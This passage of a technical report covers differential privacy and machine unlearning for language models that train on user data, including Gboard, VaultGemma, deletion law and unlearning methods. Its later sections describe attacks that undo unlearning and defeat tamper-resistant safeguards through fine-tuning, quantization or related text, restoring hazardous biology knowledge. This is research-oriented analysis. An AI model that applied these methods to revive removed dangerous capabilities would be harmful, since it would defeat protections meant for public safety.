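With δ′ at one in a million, the two terms are about 22.0 and 18.4, for a total of about 40. Any delta in the individual updates also adds up. Privacy accounting methods designed for Gaussian noise can often give a somewhat smaller total, but an epsilon near 40 is useless as a guarantee, since e^40 is about 2 × 10^17. Keeping the year's total at 1 under the same formula would require an epsilon of about 0.0044 for each update.

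A user whose data enters only one update stays at ε = 0.1. Later updates build on weights that this person influenced, but they use only other people's data, so they cannot weaken the original guarantee. For someone who contributes every week, the total over 52 weeks is 5.2 by basic composition and about 4.3 by advanced composition. Limiting how often each person contributes can therefore help far more than a modest increase in noise.

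The model may forget a person's data as it keeps learning, but this does not restore the privacy budget if someone saved the earlier checkpoints. A developer who wants a lifetime privacy guarantee must eventually stop training on a person's data, or use ever smaller epsilons.

### Noise designed for a stream of updates

DP-SGD's random sampling suits a fixed dataset. A live system usually trains on whatever has just arrived, so an attacker who knows when someone used the product also knows roughly which update contains that person's data. Methods for continual observation, which means publishing a running result while data keep arriving, don't require random sampling.

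They rely on the fact that in plain gradient descent the current weights depend on the sum of all gradients so far. If the developer adds independent noise to every update, the sum contains 1,752 noise terms after a year. These terms partly cancel, so their combined size is about √1,752, or 42, times that of one term.

Tree aggregation reduces this by adding noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more updates. For example, the total after 13 updates combines the block for updates 1–8, the block for updates 9–12 and update 13 alone, so it contains three noise terms instead of 13. With one update every five hours, a year requires 11 block sizes, from 1 to 1,024 updates. A person who contributes once appears in up to 11 blocks, so each noise term must be √11 times as large to give the same protection. A running total combines at most 11 blocks, so its noise is at most √11 × √11 = 11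 times the original size, compared with 42 times without tree aggregation.

Differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL) uses this kind of noise to train models. Matrix factorization generalizes the idea by choosing how the noise in each update should relate to the noise in earlier ones. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, write the gradients as a matrix G and the running totals as AG. They split A into two matrices, A = BC, and add noise as follows:

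noisy gradients = G + C⁻¹Z

Z is independent noise, and C⁻¹ mixes it across updates. The running totals then contain the noise BZ. C determines how large Z must be, and B determines how much of that noise reaches the weights.

With two updates, for instance, the developer could add noise z₁ to the first and z₂ − 0.5z₁ to the second. The second update then cancels half of the earlier noise, leaving 0.5z₁ + z₂ in the total. An attacker who sees both updates can use the second to learn something about z₁, so z₁ and z₂ each need 25% more variance than independent noise would need for the same privacy. If independent noise has a variance of 1 per update, the variance of the total noise falls from 2 to 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, proved that such correlations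 can improve on ordinary DP-SGD, with precise results for linear regression.

With these methods, each contribution still adds to a user's privacy loss, so developers also cap the number of rounds each device can join and set a minimum gap between those rounds.

### Google's Gboard keyboard

Google uses these methods in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to train small models that predict and correct words. Training is federated, so each phone computes a model update from its own text and sends only the update to Google's server. A phone can take part only while it is charging and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot choose phones at random as DP-SGD requires. In February 2022, Google released a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes it as, to Google's knowledge, the first production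 neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report on more than twenty later models. Each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones. For models that rerank candidate words as someone types, they published these guarantees, with delta at 10^−10:

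| Language | Training rounds | Most rounds any phone joined | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 870 | 3 | 5.13 |
| French | 1,300 | 4 | 7.31 |
| German | 1,170 | 5 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 430 | 7 | 9.56 |

The Portuguese model had the weakest privacy guarantee even though it was trained for the fewest rounds. Google estimates that only about 830,000 phones were available to train it, so the same phones had to contribute again sooner. If a million phones are available and each round uses 6,500, the gap between a phone's contributions cannot exceed about 153 rounds.

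Longer gaps strengthened privacy for the Spanish next-word model. Google raised the minimum wait from 24 to 144 hours, and the observed gap grew from 313 to 526 rounds. The privacy loss fell from 0.81 to 0.35, measured by zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a scale related to epsilon on which smaller values also mean stronger privacy. The German model's epsilon of 9.01 corresponds to 0.89 on this scale.

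Differential privacy did little to reduce the quality of these models. In live tests, people changed 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words with the new reranking models. The US English next-word model performed about as well as its non-private predecessor. By early 2023, Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reported Gboard launches with a form of matrix factorization that gives stronger privacy guarantees than tree aggregation and can run for any number of rounds.

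Gboard is strong evidence that a company can privately train a useful product on data from live use. But its models had only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and each published guarantee covers only one device and one model. For a phone that helped train both Spanish models, the combined zCDP would be 0.35 + 0.89 = 1.24, and someone with two phones would have a weaker guarantee than someone with one.

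### The cost in quality for larger models

DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable weight, so the noise does more harm to large models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained privately from the start, with an epsilon of at most 2. Its noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise across a billion weights has a total length of about 0.614 × √(10^9), or 19,400 times the clipping limit. An average batch contained 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Dividing the noise by the number of sequences shrinks it to about 4% of the largest possible average gradient. With a batch of 1,024 sequences, the noise would be 19 times the largest possible average gradient.

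The *VaultGemma* report compares its benchmark scores with those of two models trained without privacy, Google's newer Gemma 3 1B and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
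| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. The loss is especially large on TriviaQA, which makes sense because a model can learn an obscure fact only from the few documents that contain it, and differential privacy limits what it learns from each.

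The guarantee covers one 1,024-token sequence. A longer document may span several sequences, and some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data, with each copy counted separately. Under group privacy, the epsilon for a sequence repeated seven times would rise to 14.

Before training, the developers used scaling laws to predict the model's performance from its size, the number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size. Their prediction of the final loss was within 1% of the actual value. They built on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), which notes that its experiments best represent user-level privacy when the number of users is limited but each supplies endless data. A live product is in roughly that position. More sessions from the same customers provide more text, but only more customers allow larger batches of people, which reduce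 the noise relative to what the model learns.

Adapters help by reducing the number of weights that receive noise, but *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the remaining gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the pretraining data. If the original training was not private, private updates could still make email addresses from that data easier to extract, as ordinary reinforcement learning did in Zhang and Mireshghallah's tests.

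### Private preference tuning and reinforcement learning

When only people's preferences are sensitive, a developer can train the reward model with differential privacy and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. The main model learns about the preferences only through the reward model, so the same privacy guarantee applies to it. This is not enough when the prompts are also private, as a coding agent's are, because the main model is trained on them. The developer then has to either clip the main model's updates and add noise to them, or train a generator of synthetic prompts with differential privacy and use its output in place of the real prompts.

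*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the update favors those that score above the group's average. The adapted method combines the gradients from a prompt's answers and clips the result once to length C, so removing a prompt changes the total by at most C, however many answers the model writes. If the training system instead clipped the gradients of eight answers separately, each to length C, removing the prompt could change the total by as much as 8C.

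As mentioned earlier, private training achieved 85% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on the MATH benchmark. That result came from training a small adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at an epsilon of 8. Private training kept 90% of the gain on a second set of math problems but only 45% on CommonsenseQA, where there was more to gain. Adding enough noise for an epsilon of 1 lowered the MATH score by a further 0.57 points.

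The small loss on math is encouraging, but the improvements were only a few points, and the guarantee covers a single problem rather than everything a user contributes. By group privacy, a person who contributed 100 prompts would have an epsilon of 800. To protect whole users, an agent that learns from its customers would have to combine everything from each user and clip the total, and these experiments do not show how much improvement would remain.

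### Auditing with canaries

A mistake in the code can void the privacy guarantee without making the model worse. For example, if the developer publishes the random seed, anyone can reproduce the noise and subtract it. If the training system normalizes rewards across a whole batch, one person's data can alter another person's gradient before clipping.

Canaries can reveal such mistakes. The auditor adds a random half of a set of canaries to the training data and tries to tell from the finished model which half that was. Suppose the attack detects 30% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Ignoring delta and sampling error, epsilon must be at least:

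ln(0.30 / 0.01) = ln(30) ≈ 3.4

The detection rate would be too high if the developer had claimed an epsilon of 2, which limits detection to about 7.4% at the same false-alarm rate. To audit a user-level guarantee, the auditor would have to plant whole fake users, each with many sessions.

An audit can only show that the privacy loss is at least a certain size, since a better attack might reveal more. Google ran a similar audit on an early Gboard model in 2020, before it had a formal guarantee. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents auditing tools alongside JAX Privacy, the open-source library that Google used for VaultGemma.

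VaultGemma's developers ran the usual 50-token extraction test, rather than a canary audit, on about a million training samples. They found no memorized passages, even when they allowed small differences from the original text, whereas every non-private Gemma model had some on the same test. That result fits the guarantee, but the test would not detect a record that affected the weights too little for the model to recite it.

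### Epsilon and extraction risk

People worried about a leaked password want to know how likely an attacker is to obtain it. Epsilon answers a different question, namely how much their data can raise that probability. *Beyond Indistinguishability* makes this criticism with a bound from earlier work. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability p₀ before seeing the model, then afterwards the probability of guessing it is at most:

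e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

For randomly chosen numbers, and ignoring delta, the limits for one guess are:

| Epsilon | Nine-digit account number | Four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 135 million | 1 in 1,350 |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 69% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An epsilon of 10 therefore gives a long random secret useful protection, although it barely limits an attacker's ability to tell whether the person's data was in the training set. A short PIN needs a much smaller epsilon. At an epsilon of 40, the yearly total in the earlier example, the guarantee protects neither the long secret nor the PIN.

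The limits also depend on p₀, which is hard to estimate for ordinary language. When p₀ is high, as with the famous speech in the earlier example, a private model can still output the protected text. The formal proof by Liu and colleagues is less conclusive than it looks because it compares upper limits on the two risks, not the risks themselves. But high starting probabilities are a problem even without the proof. This problem matters more for copyright than for a private message that exists in only one person's data.

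Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction directly. They call an API (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. They estimate b from how highly the model ranks each correct token. If the four tokens of a short secret rank first, first, third and tenth, they assume a worst-case attacker succeeds with probability 1/1 × 1/1 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30 per query, so b is log2(30), or about 4.9.

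This number is easier to interpret than epsilon, but like any memorization test, it applies to one checkpoint. It also covers only a specific list of protected text, while differential privacy also holds for text that isn't on the list.

### Secrets that several people share

A per-user guarantee assumes that a person's secrets appear only in that person's data. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the example of Alice emailing Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the developer counts the email as only Alice's data, Bob's guarantee does not cover it, even though the medical information is his.

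Ganesh and colleagues instead attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients. Their definition requires the trained model to be nearly the same if the text of every email that any one person sent or received were replaced. To achieve this, the developer selects a subset of the emails such that nobody sent or received more than k of them. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard. A simple greedy method adds emails as long as nobody exceeds the limit, and it was competitive with more elaborate versions in most of their tests. This method favors emails with few recipients, so the training data underrepresents group discussions.

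A source file or a chat with an AI agent does not list everyone it concerns, whereas an email at least lists its recipients. If 200 engineers at one firm mention an unreleased product, a guarantee of epsilon 0.1 for each engineer weakens to epsilon 20 for the product's name, even within a single update. The developer could protect the name by treating the firm as one unit and clipping its employees' combined contribution. A shared model would then have far fewer units to learn from, so it would need more noise relative to what it learns. A model tailored to that firm would have only one unit, so with a small epsilon it could learn almost nothing.

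## Deleting a user's data from trained weights

When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase it from its database, but that doesn't change any weights already trained on it. Removing a harmful pattern requires altering the weights themselves, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), "we don't know how to do this reliably." Regulators and courts also disagree about whether the weights hold anything that a company could have a duty to delete.

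### Whether deletion rights reach the weights

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require a company to erase their personal data on several grounds, for example if they have withdrawn the consent the company relied on. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The company normally has one month to tell the person what it has done. Article 17 does not mention AI models, so it applies to weights only if they count as personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person.

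Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that model weights do not contain personal data. In its view, a language model stores relationships between fragments of words, not records about people. On that reading, a person could demand changes to a chatbot's output but would have no claim over the model itself.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous has to be judged case by case. It considers such a model anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting data about people in the training set and the risk of a user obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or not, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a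 company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is proportionate, all of it or the model itself. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission had already required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' photos.

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to cover personal information in "abstract digital formats," including AI systems capable of outputting it. People entitled to have a business delete their personal information can therefore argue that their request covers a model. The law does not specify how the business should delete the information from the model.

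Both the European and the Californian tests depend on what someone can extract from a model. After further training, DeepSeek-V3.1 listed 83 real Enron email addresses, so it would be hard to call that version anonymous. Because the answer can change with every update, a company that updates its weights every few hours would have to keep reassessing its model.

### Copyright rulings on model weights

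In November 2025, two courts considered whether weights can contain copies of copyrighted works and reached opposite results a week apart. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the import and distribution of its image generator Stable Diffusion in the UK. The High Court rejected the claim because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty did not try to prove that they had (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright, but the judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy.

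GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The Regional Court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and thought it did not need to decide how memorization works in detail. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court applied this exception only to assembling the training data, not to training the model, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. It accepted that a provider cannot easily remove data from a trained model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Bird & Bird suggests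 output filters and retraining as ways to comply.

Different evidence explains much of the conflict between the rulings. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, but nobody had shown the London court that the model in its case stored the photographs. The London ruling therefore allows a different result for a model that reproduces its training data.

These rulings are not final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) describes the case as about to reach the Court of Appeal. The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, ordering the AI music company Suno to stop storing six works as parameters in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the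 Suno judgment is not final either and that OpenAI's appeal is pending.

On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes Szpunar's view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. This view is harder to reconcile with the Munich court's reading. But Szpunar also advised the judges to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical, and the opinion does not bind them.

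Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that copyright law will treat a model as containing a work only if the work is easy to extract. Extraction would then matter in copyright as it does in privacy law, but copyright covers the wording of a text, while data protection covers facts about a person however the model words them. A model that can only paraphrase someone's medical history may therefore hold that person's data without holding a copy of the record.

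### Retraining and sharding

Because training involves randomness, exact unlearning requires the new model to have the same probability distribution as one trained only on the remaining data. Retraining from scratch without the deleted data achieves this, but doing so for every request takes far too much computation for a large model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training as a way to delete data with less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. If the developer keeps all of a user's data in one shard, deleting it requires retraining only one model. With 20 equal shards, that takes 5% of the computation of full retraining.

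Slicing further reduces the compute needed for a deletion. Suppose the developer divides each shard into ten slices. It trains the shard's model on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all ten, saving a checkpoint after each stage. The stages take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of compute. If the deleted data is in slice 8, the developer restarts from the checkpoint saved after slice 7 and repeats the last three stages, which takes 8 + 9 + 10 = 27 units. Averaged over all ten positions, a deletion takes 38.5 units, or 70% of the compute for training the shard. One deletion therefore takes 0.70 × 5%, or 3.5%, of the compute for full training, though the developer has to store 200 checkpoints.

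This advantage shrinks when requests arrive in batches. With S shards and K requests from users assigned at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). For 20 shards without slicing, this gives:

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

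If one in a thousand of a product's million users asked for deletion each month, the company would receive about 1,000 requests. If it handled them in one monthly batch, it would have to retrain every shard, so sharding would not reduce the amount of retraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues reported speed-ups of 4.63 times on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times on pictures of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the speed-up was 1.36 times, with a small loss of accuracy. With language models, each of the 20 models would also learn from only 5% of the data, and the vendor would have to run all 20 to answer each question. Wu and colleagues mention another form of exact unlearning that merges the shard models, which would leave only one model to run. Developers can also start from a shared pretrained model and shard only the fine-tuning data, but then they can't use this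 method to delete pretraining data.

Retraining to delete one user's data can expose the data of people who stay in the dataset, and it can help an attacker who kept the old version of the model. The developer must also keep everyone else's training data for as long as it may need to retrain, which conflicts with promises to delete chats after a set period.

### Replaying a model that learned from its users

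A model that learns from use resembles a single shard whose slices keep arriving. Let w₀ be the starting weights and D₁, D₂, … the batches of user data. Each update produces new weights from the previous ones:

wₜ = update(wₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

To remove a user from D₁, the developer has to recompute w₁ without that user's data and then repeat every later update, because each one built on the last. With a five-hour cycle, a request that arrives 90 days after the user's first session requires repeating 432 updates. Suppose most of the five hours goes into collecting data, and the developer can repeat an update in one hour. The live model would still gain a new update every five hours, so the replay would take 540 hours, or 22.5 days, to catch up. If a request to delete older data arrived during that time, the developer would have to start again.

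The replay would still not produce the model that would have existed without the user. The developer collected D₂ from conversations with w₁, which the deleted data had already influenced. Without that data, the model might have suggested different code, other users might have accepted or rejected it, and the later batches would have been different. Exact unlearning would need D₂(w₁′), where w₁′ is the model trained without the deleted user's data, but the developer has only D₂(w₁) and cannot rerun the conversations with w₁′.

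For reinforcement learning, the developer could weight each old answer by P′(answer) / P(answer), its probability under the recomputed model divided by its probability under the original one. This partly corrects for a different model having written the answers. But the ratio becomes unstable for long answers because small differences multiply across thousands of tokens. Reweighting also cannot supply the messages that users would have written in reply to other answers.

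Later batches may contain the deleted data itself. Suppose the model learns an unreleased product's name from one customer and suggests it to another, who leaves it in a file. If the developer trains on that second session, deleting the first customer's records leaves the name in the dataset under the second customer's account. The developer could search later sessions for distinctive strings, but would probably miss paraphrases.

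A cleaner option is to discard the live updates periodically and start again from an older checkpoint. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same public model, Kimi K2.5. Starting over removes earlier users' data from the weights, as long as the developer does not reuse their sessions, train on the old model's outputs, or carry over a reward model trained on their data.

### Requests that depend on the model's answers

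People are more likely to ask for deletion after a model reveals something about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that such requests can break deletion guarantees that hold when requests don't depend on the published models.

For example, suppose a developer spreads 100 people's records at random over two shards, and the model trained on shard 1 leaks personal details. Everyone in that shard notices and asks for deletion, which leaves shard 1 empty and all the remaining people in shard 2. If the developer had trained from scratch on those people alone, it would almost certainly have divided them between both shards. The empty shard therefore reveals information about who left, even though the developer retrained correctly after every request. Gupta and colleagues turned this idea into a working attack on SISA using three standard image datasets.

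Their remedy is to hide the random choices, such as who is in which shard, by adding differentially private noise to what the developer publishes. If the published models reveal little about those choices, people's deletion requests can't depend on them much, and the usual guarantees still hold in a slightly weaker form.

Chourasia and Shah (2023) found in *Forget Unlearning* that even full retraining may not protect a deleted record when deletion requests are adaptive. Suppose Bob asks for deletion only because the model revealed something about Anna. Bob's absence from the dataset then reveals something about Anna's record, even after her data has been deleted. They conclude that deleted records can be private only if the existing records are private too. The problem is worse for a model that learns from use, because its earlier answers influence what people do in every later session as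 well as who asks for deletion.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, usually with a few minutes or hours of training instead of a complete rerun. Some methods guarantee how closely the result matches a retrained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) requires the adjusted model to be hard to distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data, using the same kind of epsilon as differential privacy. Its proofs cover linear models and similarly simple cases. A large model trained with a small enough user-level epsilon would meet such a standard without any adjustment, because no user has much effect on it.

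The methods developers use on large language models lack such proofs. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make a text less probable. Since a probability can always fall further, the method has no natural stopping point and soon damages the model's other abilities. Developers therefore usually add a second term that rewards good predictions on text they want the model to retain.

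*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), introduced by Zhang, Lin and colleagues in 2024, makes each step smaller as the model forgets. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step by:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1. With β = 0.1, once the probability has fallen to a ten-billionth of its original value, r^β is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.18. The method keeps pushing the probability down, but more and more gently. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

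*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove hazardous knowledge. For text on the unwanted subject, training pushes the activations in one layer towards a fixed random direction, which confuses the later layers. For other text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model:

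loss = |activations on unwanted text − c × u|² + α × |activations on other text − original activations|²

Here u is the random direction, c sets how far the activations move, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU targets a whole subject, so it suits a dangerous topic better than one customer's sessions, whose content overlaps with other customers' sessions.

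### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU from 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can learn about them only from this fine-tuning, and researchers can train a comparison model with little compute that never saw the authors to be forgotten.

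TOFU's *forget quality* compares the probability that each of the two models assigns to wrong answers relative to a correct one. A statistical test then gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of results came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 means the unlearning has visibly failed. The benchmark separately measures whether the unlearned model can still answer questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the wider world. None of the basic methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, made the model forget effectively.

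MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), tests deletion methods on news articles and Harry Potter books, and evaluates the results in more ways. It checks whether the model still recites the deleted text, whether it can still answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can reveal that the text was in the training data. It also measures the damage to the model's other knowledge, and how well a method handles large deletions and repeated requests.

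Most of the eight methods tested on 7-billion-parameter models reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage under membership inference. A method can fail this test by suppressing a deleted message too strongly, because if the model assigns it a far lower probability than similar messages it has never seen, the gap reveals that the message was removed.

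Both benchmarks judge a model by its outputs and probabilities at one moment. They do not show what happens when someone trains it again.

### Bringing deleted data back

In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models that had undergone unlearning on small amounts of loosely related public text. General encyclopedia information about the Harry Potter series was enough to make one model recite passages from the books again. Public medical articles likewise restored hazardous biology knowledge. Neither kind of text contained the answers the models then gave.

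In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had supposedly removed. Unrelated examples could not have taught the model those abilities, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning undid whatever kept the model from using it.

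With related examples, it is harder to tell whether a model has recovered old knowledge or learned it anew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two:

1. They took a set of facts of one kind, such as the years in which various events happened, chosen so that knowing some did not help anyone guess the others.
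2. They applied an unlearning method to the whole set.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the facts.
4. They tested it on the rest, which the fine-tuning had not included.

For facts learned in pretraining, teaching the model some of the unlearned facts again recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others. A model that had answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning, for example, would return to about 70% on the facts it wasn't retaught. The unlearning methods had mostly made the facts harder to access.

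However, the results also suggest that unlearning is more robust for information learned in a separate fine-tuning stage, such as invented people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that benchmarks like TOFU may therefore make unlearning methods look better than they are. The finding is mildly encouraging for user data, since chats usually enter a model late in training. But a secret that recurs in thousands of sessions over many months may be harder to remove, like a fact from pretraining, and nobody appears to have tested this.

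Deleted data can return without any training when a model is quantized. Vendors often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them run faster and use less memory. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.298, and quantization then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.3, so the change is lost. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured this effect for unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. These methods protect the rest of the model by making only small changes, which rounding erases. The researchers suggest making larger changes to a selected part of the weights.

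An attacker who kept the old version needs neither training nor rounding, as the *TRACE* attack showed.

### Relearning from ordinary use

The threat in relearning studies is usually an attacker who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. When a model learns from use, the vendor does the further training itself. Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes a model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether the rest return, fits this situation closely. If an engineer has their data deleted, their colleagues' later sessions correspond to the facts used for fine-tuning, and the engineer's old file paths and project names correspond to the rest.

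This is an inference from other experiments, since none of the relearning tests ran on a live product. An attacker also picks training data to revive the deleted text, whereas a large batch from many customers changes the weights in many different ways, and thousands of steps of such training may make the text harder to recover. But the Enron addresses that resurfaced in Zhang and Mireshghallah's tests show that data can return without the vendor intending it.

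Other users can also put the information back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can use forgotten knowledge again if someone supplies it in the prompt. If the model is frozen, that effect ends with the conversation, but a model that trains on the conversation may write the information into its weights again.

A vendor would therefore have to check after every update whether deleted data has come back. But it can't measure the probability the model gives a deleted message without keeping the message. It could instead keep a hash, a short code computed from the message that does not reveal it, and compare that with hashes of the model's outputs. This would catch exact copies but not paraphrases or a rise in the message's probability. The vendor could avoid this problem by using canaries, which are fake users with made-up secrets. It would delete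 them by the same procedure as real users and keep testing whether their secrets come back.

### Making deletion last

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an idealized case. They trained a model that had learned unwanted information to imitate one that had never seen it, until the two behaved alike. A few steps of fine-tuning still restored the unwanted abilities. Matching a retrained model's outputs, which is roughly what TOFU rewards, therefore does not prove that any information has left the weights.

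Their solution is to pass on the behavior and leave the weights behind. They trained a new student with random starting weights to match the unlearned model's outputs. The student learned what the unlearned model did but did not acquire the abilities hidden in its weights. Since training a student from random weights is expensive, they also proposed a compromise called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

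starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random noise

A larger α leaves less of the old model intact, so the student needs more training to recover its useful abilities. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much compute.

These tests mainly concerned broad abilities, such as arithmetic or a second language, and most used small models. The best supporting evidence for individual records comes from Borkar and colleagues, who found that a distilled student inherited only about 0.9% of the passages that its teacher alone had memorized. A saving of 20–40% is useful for a model released twice a year but too small for one that changes every five hours, unless the vendor batches deletion requests and distills only occasionally.

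*Tamper-resistant* methods try to make the original model resist relearning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the starting weights so that the simulated attacks failed. The resulting models withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in many tests. Later the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. The approach is also poorly suited to a model that is supposed to keep learning, because weights that resist training on a customer's old project may also resist learning from that customer's colleagues.

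Keeping data out of training works better than removing it afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. A vendor could filter out account numbers in the same way, but it cannot do this for the sessions of users who later ask for deletion, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be.

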